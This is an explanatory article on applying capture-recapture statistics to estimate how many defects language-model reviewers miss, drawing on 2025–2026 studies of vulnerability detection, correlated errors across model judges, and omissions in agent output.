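For a fixed model, prompt and effort level, each defect has some probability p of being reported in a single run. That probability is the same in every run, and separate sessions don't influence each other. These are the assumptions behind Chao's bound, and repeated runs of one model satisfy them better than any mixed panel of reviewers can. The result is therefore a true lower bound on the number of defects, apart from chance, false findings and matching errors, but it can be far below the real number.

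Suppose a piece of work has 100 defects. The model reports 40 of them with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.3, and it never reports the other 40. One run finds 42 defects on average. Five runs find about 57, of which about 7 appear in only one run and between 6 and 7 appear in exactly two. Chao's bound comes to about 60, which is the number of defects the model can find. It omits the 40 that the model never reports because they don't affect the counts. With more runs, fewer defects appear only once and the estimate settles at 60.

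*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern with real vulnerabilities. The researchers chose four plugins for WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites. Each plugin contained one publicly documented vulnerability, which they confirmed by exploiting it. Six models searched each plugin's source code three times with each of five prompts, producing 360 reports. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reported the known vulnerability in 63% of its attempts. Gemini 3.1 and the open-weight model MiniMax M2.5 reached 48%, GPT-5.4 reached 47%, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen reached 35% and 37%.

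For each pairing of a prompt with a plugin, the three runs either agreed, by all finding the vulnerability or all missing it, or gave mixed results. Gemini's runs agreed in 95% of the 20 pairings, GPT-5.4's in 85%, Claude's and MiniMax's in 75%, and those of the two Qwen models in 50%. None of the models ever found the vulnerability in one of the plugins, Responsive Lightbox, so each model missed it under all five prompts. Given that, these percentages and the detection rates of the separate runs leave only one possible set of frequencies for each of the first four models. If every pairing counts as a separate target, Chao's bound can be compared with the true number, which is 20:

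| Model | Found in all three runs | In two | In one | In none | Misses implied by Chao's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The 20 targets are only four vulnerabilities, each under five prompts, so the table is a small test, but the pattern is clear. Gemini was the most consistent of the six models, yet it missed half of the targets, and three runs of it would suggest that it had missed none.

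All five of Claude's complete misses concern Responsive Lightbox. The six models failed in all 90 attempts on this plugin, even though 36 of the attempts used prompts that named the right type of vulnerability. The flaw is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser. The plugin first neutralises the special characters in a visitor's comment, the standard defence, but then edits the text in a way that undoes the protection. According to their reasoning logs, the models that looked at this code saw the first step and concluded that it was safe. The vulnerability also requires a setting that is off by default, which may have contributed to some of the misses. Semgrep, a conventional code scanner run for comparison, missed this flaw and the other three.

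Changing the model helped with some of the other vulnerabilities. Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini did better on an SQL injection than the models the researchers hosted themselves, but worse on a flaw in the W3 Total Cache plugin that lets an attacker run commands on the server. Repeated runs of one model would not have revealed either weakness.

Larger programs give a similar result with newer models. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed between January 2025 and July 2026, and had models search the code as it stood before the fixes. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ten times and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 five times. If two runs report equally many findings, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of a single run's recall is simply the share of its findings that the other run repeats. That share can be compared with how many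 of the maintainers' bugs a run actually found:

| Model | Findings repeated by another run | Recall on the maintainers' bugs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 57% | 7.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 63% | 15.9% |

Each run of Luna found about one in thirteen of the bugs that people had thought worth fixing, but a user who relied on the overlap between two runs would think that each had found more than half of the bugs in the code. Errors in this set of bugs can't explain the gap, since a manual check of 100 of them rejected only 12. The models' findings were also mostly real. A panel of four of the tested models, including Luna, judged about 85% of the findings to be real, and a human grader largely agreed with the panel's verdicts. The models repeatedly found one set of real bugs, but most of the bugs that the maintainers fixed were outside it.

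Five runs of Muse Spark together found 26.7% of the maintainers' bugs, up from 15.9% for one run, but still missed almost three quarters. Switching to another model would probably have caught few of the bugs that Luna missed. Other models found only 5% of the bugs that all nine Luna runs missed, compared with 87% of those that all nine found.

The number of defects that a model "can find" is also less definite than the example with 100 defects suggests. It depends on the setting. A single run of Luna at its highest effort level found 17.3% of the maintainers' bugs, more than twice as many as a run at medium effort. Even for one setting, there may be no fixed number. Paina and colleagues found that a statistical model with a stable core of frequent findings and an infinite supply of rare ones described the repeated runs well. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* set in advance how flat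 the curve of total findings would have to become to count as a limit. The curve did not become that flat, so the paper reports diminishing returns but no limit. A user who keeps rerunning a model may therefore keep getting new findings, while whole categories of defects never appear.

Žatuchin (2026), in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, used more repetitions, but counted brand names rather than defects. He put 50 questions such as "What is the best CRM for small businesses?" to six models, 15 times each, and recorded which organisations the answers mentioned. Ten calls typically recovered 93% to 95% of the organisations a model mentioned across all 15, so more calls to the same model seemed unlikely to add much. Yet for the median question, even the best model mentioned only 83% of the organisations named by the six models combined.

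His data also show a weakness of Chao's bound on short lists. The formula divides by the number of items that appear exactly twice. When there are none, the usual substitute for the added term is (t − 1)/t × f1(f1 − 1)/2, which is zero if only one item appears exactly once. For one of the models this happened on 12 of the 50 questions. The estimate implied that the list was complete, although one of the 15 calls had added a name that no other call produced. The same could easily happen in a code review with eight or ten findings.

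### Prompts that look for different things

Asking for a specific type of defect can uncover ones that a general prompt never turns up. In the plugin study, prompts that named the type of vulnerability did better overall than prompts that asked for any common type. Longer and more detailed instructions made little difference. Specialised prompts may also help with files that contain many vulnerabilities, where *MultiVulnBench* (Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues) reports that recall collapses.

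*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) describes VSAT, a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima that estimates how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is. VSAT reportedly treats each of several specialised prompts, or audit "lenses", as one capture occasion.

Reviewers who look for different kinds of defects will find different defects, even when few are left. Suppose that a web application has 50 security defects and 50 accessibility defects. A security prompt finds 80% of the security defects and 10% of the accessibility defects, and an accessibility prompt does the reverse. Each finds 45 defects, and on average 8 of these are the same, 4 of each kind. Together they find 82 of the 100. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is 45 × 45 / 8, or about 253, which implies that 171 defects are still unfound when the true number is 18.

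Chao's formula also gives 253, so its "lower bound" is two and a half times the true number. Its proof assumes that every reviewer has the same chance of finding a given defect, but specialised prompts are designed to make those chances differ. If each prompt had produced only findings on its own subject, the lists would not have overlapped and neither formula would have given a usable estimate.

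Another round of review with the same two prompts would not lower the estimate much, because the lists would still hardly overlap. The two kinds of error can also cancel out. If the application had another 153 defects of kinds that neither prompt covers, the estimate of 253 would be exactly right, and the two lists would look the same as before. A user can't tell from the overlap whether a high estimate reflects many missed defects or just two prompts that find different kinds of defects.

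In *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing*, Karanam and Kennady (2025) had agents test web applications, mainly an online shop that the researchers had built themselves. Each agent played one of nine personas, including an online shopper, an accessibility tester and an attacker. Only about 12% of the bugs were found by more than one persona. The security personas found most of the injection flaws, and the accessibility and design personas found most of the problems with navigation and error messages.

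For every 100 bugs found, that leaves 88 singletons and at most 12 bugs that exactly two personas found. With nine capture occasions, Chao's formula adds at least 8/9 × 88²/(2 × 12), or about 287, undetected bugs, which would imply that the nine personas together had found at most about a quarter of the bugs. Karanam and Kennady don't say how many bugs the shop contained in that experiment, so this estimate can't be checked directly. But in a separate test with 20 planted bugs, committees of three agents missed only two. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones might stray outside their assigned roles more or less often.

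Some systems divide the work so that no two agents answer the same question. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) derives 1,033 rules from past security fixes, uses ordinary software to find every place in a program where a rule might apply, and gives each place and its rule to a separate agent. These narrow tasks make it possible to use cheaper models and run many agents at once. But because the tasks don't overlap, the system produces no recaptures, and its results contain no information about what it missed.

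A user who wants both the coverage of specialised prompts and an estimate can run each prompt at least twice and estimate each kind of defect separately. In the example, two sessions with the security prompt would each find 40 of the 50 security defects. If all of these were equally easy to find, the sessions would have 32 findings in common, and the estimate would be 40 × 40 / 32, or 50. The accessibility prompt would give another 50, and the sum would be right. In practice the sum would usually be too low, because sessions with the same prompt tend to miss the same defects and no prompt covers the remaining kinds. Apart from the effect of invented findings, the user would at least know the direction of the error.

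## How often different models make the same errors

Two sessions with one model tend to miss the same defects, so a user who wants independent reviewers will eventually add a second model. How much that helps depends on how often the two models make the same errors. Several groups have measured this since 2025, with far more models than anyone has tried as reviewers. Nearly all of them had models answer exam questions or act as judges. Each model had to answer every item, so these studies didn't test whether it would notice a problem unprompted. Most of them do have an answer key that doesn't depend on the models, so researchers can count the items that every model got wrong.

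### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took most of the answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, HuggingFace's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford University's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

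When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing would have produced a match 33% of the time, because each question has three wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, against 13% for random guessing. Every HuggingFace pair and 97.5% of the Helm pairs matched more often than chance.

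A regression then gave the features that go with more matching. The changes are in percentage points:

| Feature of the pair | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | +1.4 | +5.5 |
| Both models more accurate by one standard deviation | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On HELM, how often two models choose the same wrong answer depends far more on their accuracy than on whether they come from the same company. Two accurate models from different companies do so more often than two average models from the same company.

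Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of 0.65. An error is the difference between a model's rating and a human's rating of the same résumé, so any quirk in the human rating counts as an error by both models and raises the correlation.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with another measure. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike they are. An older measure called error consistency corrects for this. It starts from the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and compares it with the share expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

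k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree in this sense on 82% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, has the same form but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities a model assigns to all the options, not just its first choice. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

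Capture-recapture depends on how often two models fail on the same items, because a reviewer that overlooks a defect reports nothing instead of choosing a wrong answer. Neither study's headline measure captures this directly, and the models in both are old by now. Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 40, and they might choose the same wrong answer on 24 of those, which is 60%. If they fail on the same 200 questions and choose the same wrong answer on 120, that is also 60%, but the rate of joint errors is 20% instead of 4%. Error consistency is closer to the measure needed, because for two equally accurate models k is the correlation between their errors.

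### Failing on the same items

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the joint-miss rate into two terms. If q1 and q2 are the two models' separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

joint-miss rate = q1 × q2 + ρ × √(q1(1 − q1) × q2(1 − q2))

The first term is the share of defects that two models would both miss if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra share due to correlation. The formula was applied to 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) judging whether claims were true, where accepting a false claim corresponds to missing a defect. The average pair jointly accepted 13.3% of the false claims. Independent errors would produce 9.3 percentage points of this, and correlation adds the other 4.0. These figures are adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes too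 often. Without the adjustment, the average pair jointly accepted 30.2%.

In Kim and colleagues' data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the Helm questions and were both wrong on about 22%, although the two models have no publicly stated connection. Since they almost never differed, each must have been wrong on about 22%, and independent models with that error rate would both have been wrong on only about 5%. A user who picked these two as reviewers because they came from different companies would have gained little from the second.

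In Song's experiment with planted errors, Claude and GPT-5.4 worked as reviewers, and the correlation between their misses was 0.31. Both models missed the same error 43% of the time, compared with about 36% expected if their misses had been independent.

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) compare how often models all miss the same error with the product of their separate miss rates, which is the rate expected if their misses were independent. They took true statements from a fact-checking dataset, changed a number in 300 and a name in another 300, and asked three small models whether each statement was true. All three accepted the same false statement 3.1 times as often as expected when a number was wrong, and 18.1 times as often when a name was wrong. Yet the average correlation between two models' misses was almost the same, at 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names.

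The multiples can differ this much because they depend on how often each model misses defects. If two reviewers have the same miss rate q and their misses have correlation ρ, they both miss a defect 1 + ρ(1 − q)/q times as often as they would if their misses were independent. With a correlation of 0.4, that is 1.4 times as often if each reviewer misses half the defects, and 4.6 times if each misses a tenth. So at a given correlation, better reviewers miss fewer defects together, but correlation accounts for a larger share of those joint misses.

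With a correlation of this size, the estimated total is close to correct, but the estimated number of remaining defects is far too low. If two reviewers each find 80% of the defects and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, the estimated total is only 9% too low. But the estimated number of defects that both reviewers missed is about one in every hundred, when the true number is ten.

### Nine judges worth about two

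A panel's shared errors can also be expressed as an effective number of reviewers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Each pair had been labeled by 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

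The effective number comes from a standard formula in survey statistics:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If n judges have errors with equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single judge's error. For independent judges, the ratio is 1/n, so n correlated judges are as reliable as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For Kohli's panel, that is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Nine judges would be equivalent to exactly two independent ones if the correlation were 0.44. Adding judges with the same correlation would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent judges can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.56 here.

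This number describes how reliable an average or a vote is. For capture-recapture, the number of items that all nine models got wrong is more useful. There were 51 such items, or 5.1% of the total. If the models' errors were independent, the expected number, calculated from the product of their nine error rates, would be only 0.04. Two independent judges with the panel's average error rate would both be wrong on 10.5% of the items, and three would all be wrong on 3.4%. By this measure too, the nine models were worth between two and three independent judges.

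In the same data, all nine models were wrong on 51 items. They chose the same wrong label on 29 of these, since the panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of them. On the other 22, they disagreed about which wrong label to give. That disagreement would make no difference if the error were a missed defect, because all nine models would still have missed it.

Kohli tried rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the models' answers more random, and the correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. Asking the models to reason before answering raised it to 0.46.

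People did better on this measure. Across three datasets, ten human labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16 by the same formula. The comparison favours the humans, though, because the answer key is the most common human label, so a misreading shared by most people counts as correct.

Other 2026 panels found both weaker and stronger correlation than Kohli's. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) enlarged the panel to 32 models on the same three datasets. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. The correlation was weakest in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where ten open-weight models chose the better of two answers on the RewardBench benchmark. It was strongest in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), where small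 models estimated unfamiliar quantities.

| Source | Task | Panel size | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Estimating quantities | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* | Comparing sentences | 32 | 0.43–0.49 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Kohli | RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Kohli | Comparing sentences | 9 | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
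| *SynthAVE* | Checking product data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | RewardBench | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

Kohli's formula gives the correlations for the 32-model panel from its effective numbers. The two results on RewardBench, 0.44 and 0.21, show how much the choice of models can affect the correlation, even on one benchmark. A user therefore can't assume that one panel's correlation holds for another.

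Correlations between numerical errors can overstate how much models share blind spots. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and quotes 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so part of the 0.77 does not come from shared blind spots.

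### When the panel has three or more models

With three or more reviewers, knowing the exact correlation between every pair isn't enough to work out how often all of them fail together, as Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. For example, three reviewers could each miss 50 of 100 defects, which are divided into four groups of 25. In the first case, all three find the first group, and a different pair misses each of the other groups. In the second case, all three miss the first group, and a different single reviewer misses each of the others. In both cases, any two reviewers share 25 misses, as they would if their errors were independent. But in the first case every defect is found by at least one reviewer, while in the second all three miss the same 25.

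Chen's data are also more recent than most. The study gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted that they would all fail on 2.3%. In random subsets of the models, the predicted and observed rates matched for pairs, but the gap between them widened as the number of models grew.

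Chen tested 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, and all of them failed the same 5. On GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, for each of 130 questions at least one of 52 models answered correctly. But GPQA is multiple choice, and with so many models, at least one will nearly always pick the right option, if only by luck. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked the models to write their own answers, every model got the same 10 wrong. Listing the defects in a piece of work is also open-ended, so the results without options are a better guide to what all the reviewers would miss.

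### Wrong answer keys, hard items and shared training

A mistake in the answer key looks like an error the models share, because every model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong. This may explain part of the finding that better models make more similar mistakes. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, those questions make up less than a tenth of the errors of a model that scores 60%, but almost a third of the errors of one that scores 90%.

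The problem could affect Chen's mathematics results. The best single model scored only 83.6% on the benchmark, well below the usual score for leading models, so the grading program may have rejected some correct answers. Chen had already replaced one grading program because it marked wordy models' correct answers as wrong.

In other studies, errors in the answer key seem to matter less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* identified 5.5% of its items as possible key errors, and removing those items changed the models' average error per item by about 5%. Gorbett and colleagues compared error correlations across datasets, reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity as well as from their answers. With the internal readings, the correlation was higher on a set of carefully checked statements than on the dataset with the least reliable labels,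 whereas wrong labels would produce the opposite pattern.

Some items are also hard for everyone, including people, which could explain part of the correlation. To measure how much, Kohli sorted the sentence pairs into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed, then shuffled each model's errors within each group. Shuffling preserves each model's error rate and the effect of difficulty, but breaks every other connection between the models. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for people accounts for about a sixth of the original correlation. Using more groups would measure difficulty more precisely and explain somewhat more. Goel and colleagues also found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

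The shared errors that remain after this test aren't necessarily due to bias. An item that people find easy may still be hard for any language model, and the test can't distinguish that difficulty from a mistake the models have all learned. The direction of the errors is stronger evidence of a shared bias. When all nine of Kohli's models were wrong, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction", which is the right label for only 16.5% of the items.

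The usual explanation is that the models learned from much the same text. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by varying the training data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* makes the closest comparison, between two judges trained identically except for the random starting point. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The two judges also had the same design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that a different design may not be enough to make models err differently, and that similarity rises more steeply with accuracy among models given additional training to follow instructions.

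Judges may also make the same errors because they interpret instructions in similar ways. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models and models built specifically to give verdicts made errors in the same places. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including shared training, reading the marking instructions too literally and being reluctant to award top marks, but concludes that its data can't distinguish between them.

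Missing knowledge is a more likely cause in Zhou and Lin's experiment, because nothing in a statement with an altered name shows that the name is wrong. When the researchers gave the same three models a trusted reference text, no false statement got past all three. They present this result as a best case, not as proof of why the models had failed. The cause matters to users because a reference text can fill a gap in knowledge but won't necessarily stop reviewers from misinterpreting an instruction in the same way.

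### A second model or a second company

Errors are much less correlated between different models than between repeated runs of the same model. In one of Chen's comparisons, the error correlation was 0.80 between repeated answers from a single model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. For the small models that estimated quantities, the figures were 0.91 and 0.59.

Choosing the second model from another company usually adds less:

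| Source | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder benchmark | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, comparing sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference between the two kinds of pair. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs consisted of models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each family, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93, apparently because the best models fail on the same difficult items.

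A lower correlation also doesn't necessarily mean fewer joint misses. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the joint-miss rate only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the joint-miss rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

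This follows from the formula, because correlation produces only about half of the joint misses in these data, and the other half depends on how often each model errs on its own. A user who wants fewer missed defects should therefore care at least as much about each reviewer's recall as about which company made it. The estimate's error, however, comes from the correlation term alone, so using a reviewer from a second company can make the estimate more accurate even if the two reviewers miss just as many defects.

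How often two models make the same errors depends more on which models they are than on whether they come from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues found joint-miss rates from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 recent models on everyday questions containing a misleading cue, and compared which questions each pair failed. Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs, while the five most similar pairs consisted of weaker open-weight models. This runs against the earlier finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes, at least for this kind of question.

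### Three judges that looked independent

One small test, *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, found almost no correlation between the errors of models from different companies. It is an example in the documentation of NTQR, Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel's software for evaluating judges without an answer key. The example is undated, but its judges, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and GPT-4-Turbo, are several generations old. Each judge read 281 worked arithmetic solutions by another model, PaLM 2, and decided whether the reasoning was wrong. The reasoning was wrong in 237 of them.

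The documentation reports a largest "pair correlation" of about 1.2%, but this is a covariance, which is smaller than the correlation because it isn't scaled by how much each judge's errors vary. The correlations between the three pairs of judges on the wrong solutions are −0.03, −0.01 and 0.12. All three judges missed 23 of the 237 wrong solutions, compared with the 21 expected if their errors were independent.

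NTQR publishes every combination of votes, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate can be compared with the true number. Counting only the solutions that really were wrong, it gives:

| Pair | Caught by the first | Caught by the second | Caught by both | Estimated total (true total 237) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro and Mistral Large | 21 | 26 | 2 | 273 |
| Gemini Pro and GPT-4-Turbo | 21 | 211 | 18 | 246 |
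| Mistral Large and GPT-4-Turbo | 26 | 211 | 26 | 211 |

These totals are much closer than those from Song's reviewers. For the last pair, the estimate is still that nothing is left to find, although the two judges missed 26 wrong solutions. GPT-4-Turbo caught every wrong solution that Mistral caught, which gives the highest correlation possible at these detection rates. Independent judges would overlap this completely about one time in 25, so the overlap may be due to chance.

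The near-independence offers limited reassurance because the judges hardly distinguished right solutions from wrong ones. Gemini and Mistral each objected to 27 of the 281 solutions, while GPT-4-Turbo objected to 234, including more than half of the correct ones. A judge that gives nearly the same verdict every time has few opportunities to make errors that correlate with another judge's. NTQR's formula for independent judges also gave Mistral an impossible accuracy of 103.6% on the correct solutions, which shows that the judges weren't fully independent.

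Parit Kansal's 2026 code repository applied capture-recapture to model judges that looked for labelling errors in data. According to Theodoro, its intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a raw count.

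## Defects that every model reviewer tends to miss

Suppose an agent's work has 100 defects, 20 of which neither of two model reviewers can detect. Each reviewer independently finds 60 of the other 80, so 45 defects are found by both and 75 by at least one. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is 60 × 60 / 45, or 80, which implies that the reviewers missed 5 defects instead of the actual 25.

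The correlation between their misses is 0.375, about what many of the judge panels showed. A correlation of that size could mean that reviewers are slightly alike on everything, or that a fifth of the defects are out of reach for all of them. Adding reviewers doesn't help in the second case. The next table assumes that each new reviewer also finds 75% of the 80 visible defects:

| Reviewers | Defects found | Estimated total | Standard error | Implied misses | Real misses |
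|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 80 | 3.0 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 79 | 80 | 1.2 | 1 | 21 |
| 5 | 80 | 80 | 0.3 | 0 | 20 |

With five reviewers, a 95% interval would run from about 79 to 81. Each extra reviewer's list adds evidence only about the 80 visible defects, not the other 20.

In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026), four open-weight models searched 15,600 annual reports of US companies for loan conditions with a numerical threshold, such as a cap on the company's debt relative to its earnings. All four read the same selected passages, with the same prompt and the same rules for what counted. Stronger models from Anthropic and OpenAI then read 420 of the filings in full. From their answers, Gun estimates that about 31% of filings state a threshold, and that in about an eighth of these, or 3.7% of all filings, none of the four models flagged one.

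If a filing with a threshold counts as a defect, the published rates allow a Lincoln-Petersen estimate for each pair of models. The six estimates imply that both models in a pair missed a threshold in 0.3% to 0.5% of filings. But all four models missed one in 3.7% of filings, so the real share for any pair must be at least that high, about eight times the highest estimate. Gun's 3.7% figure has a wide interval (1.8% to 6.6%), but even the low end is nearly four times the highest estimate.

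Gun traced all 16 joint misses in the main sample to rules that the models shared. Eight were kinds of clause that the prompt didn't ask for, five lay outside the selected passages, and two gave the threshold as a formula, which a later step ignored. In the last case, all four models had found the clause, but a program rejected their quotations because the sentence crossed a page break.

More models would have made the same mistakes. In 310 filings, all four models found a threshold only when the attached loan agreements counted as part of the filing. Gun later ran two more models on the same passages, and they did the same in 270 of those filings. Giving every reviewer the same excerpt of an agent's work, or the same description of what to look for, creates a similar blind spot, even if the models come from different companies.

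### Errors that span a conversation

A scoring form can also hide defects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, June 2026) studies an agent that takes food and drink orders for restaurant brands in Southeast Asia. It uses simulated conversations with a Singapore coffee brand, most of them five to nine user turns long. A model judge gave each conversation a pass or fail for intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. People also read the full transcripts, including the agent's tool calls.

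In one batch, the human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automated check caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, and the check flagged none. The paper sorts typical problems by how much of the conversation a reviewer must consider:

| What the reviewer must consider | Example | How often caught |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | An invented statistic, or a reply in the wrong language | Medium |
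| One turn and the cart | A wrong price | Low |
| Several turns | An item the customer never ordered, or an order placed without confirmation | Low or very low |
| The whole conversation | "Confirm my order", when the agent has lost track of which order | Almost never |

One test customer mentions a dairy allergy and in the same message asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent's reply may be polite and fluent, but a reviewer has to check what was already in the cart to tell whether the reply is safe.

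The miss rates come from the automated check that decides whether a version can ship, so they are weaker evidence about what models can notice than they seem. That check fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, doesn't answer or breaks a fixed rule, and it ignores the judge's scores and notes. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a suspected-bug note on 125, and the check failed none. Of those notes, 114 described problems with the cart or the confirmation step, mostly of kinds that span several turns. The judge scored 113 of these under "brand voice" because the form had no better category. The form didn't cover the kinds of problem that made up half of the 30 recurring ones people found.

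Nobody matched the judge's notes to the confirmed defects, so its recall is unknown. Many of the notes may also be false. Two people labelled a sample of 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output, and one found defects in 15 while the other found them in 9. The judge flagged a possible bug in more than half of the 220 conversations it reviewed. The two people agreed on 8 conversations, which gives a Lincoln-Petersen estimate of about 17 conversations with defects, one more than the 16 they found between them.

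Zhang and colleagues didn't try another judge or prompt, so they don't know whether a different one would have caught the missed cases. They suggest adding the missing categories and showing the judge how the cart and other records change from turn to turn. They expect the added categories alone to help little with errors that span several turns. A model reviewer that lists defects freely isn't limited to preset categories, but it still needs to see the whole record of what the agent did.

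### Parts that are missing from the work

A reviewer can more easily miss a section that the user asked for and the agent left out than a wrong figure, which is there to read and check. The rest of the report may be faultless, so to find the omission the reviewer has to work out everything the request required and look for each part.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why missing items are harder in principle to detect than wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer could tell, without error, whether any item it thought of belonged in the work. It would catch every wrong item, because it could check each item in the work. But it still couldn't distinguish complete work from work that lacks an item the reviewer never thinks of, because every check it makes would give the same answer in both cases.

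*AbsenceBench* (2025) tested an easy version of finding omissions, in which a model sees a document and a copy with parts removed, and has to name what is gone. According to a later paper on medical notes, models scored between 86% and 99.5% at spotting added text, and their scores dropped by an average of 56.9% for removed text. Marking each gap with a placeholder helped a lot. This fits the hypothesis that attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate parts of a text to each other, has nothing to act on where text is missing. Models also did worse when fewer parts were missing, which is a problem for reviewing work that is nearly complete.

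A reviewer of an agent's work has no complete copy to compare it with. The later paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested judges in a situation closer to this, giving them the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarising it. The researchers had removed a fact established in the consultation from 293 notes, and had added or altered a fact in 202. They measured how often a judge rated the flawed note below the correct version, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 50%.

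Eight versions of a judge built on one GPT model scored 79% to 94% on added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% on missing ones. Asking the best version eight times instead of once raised its score on missing facts from 58.5% to 63.4%. A Gemini model with two of the same prompts scored 95% and 96% on added or altered facts, and 55% and 68% on missing ones.

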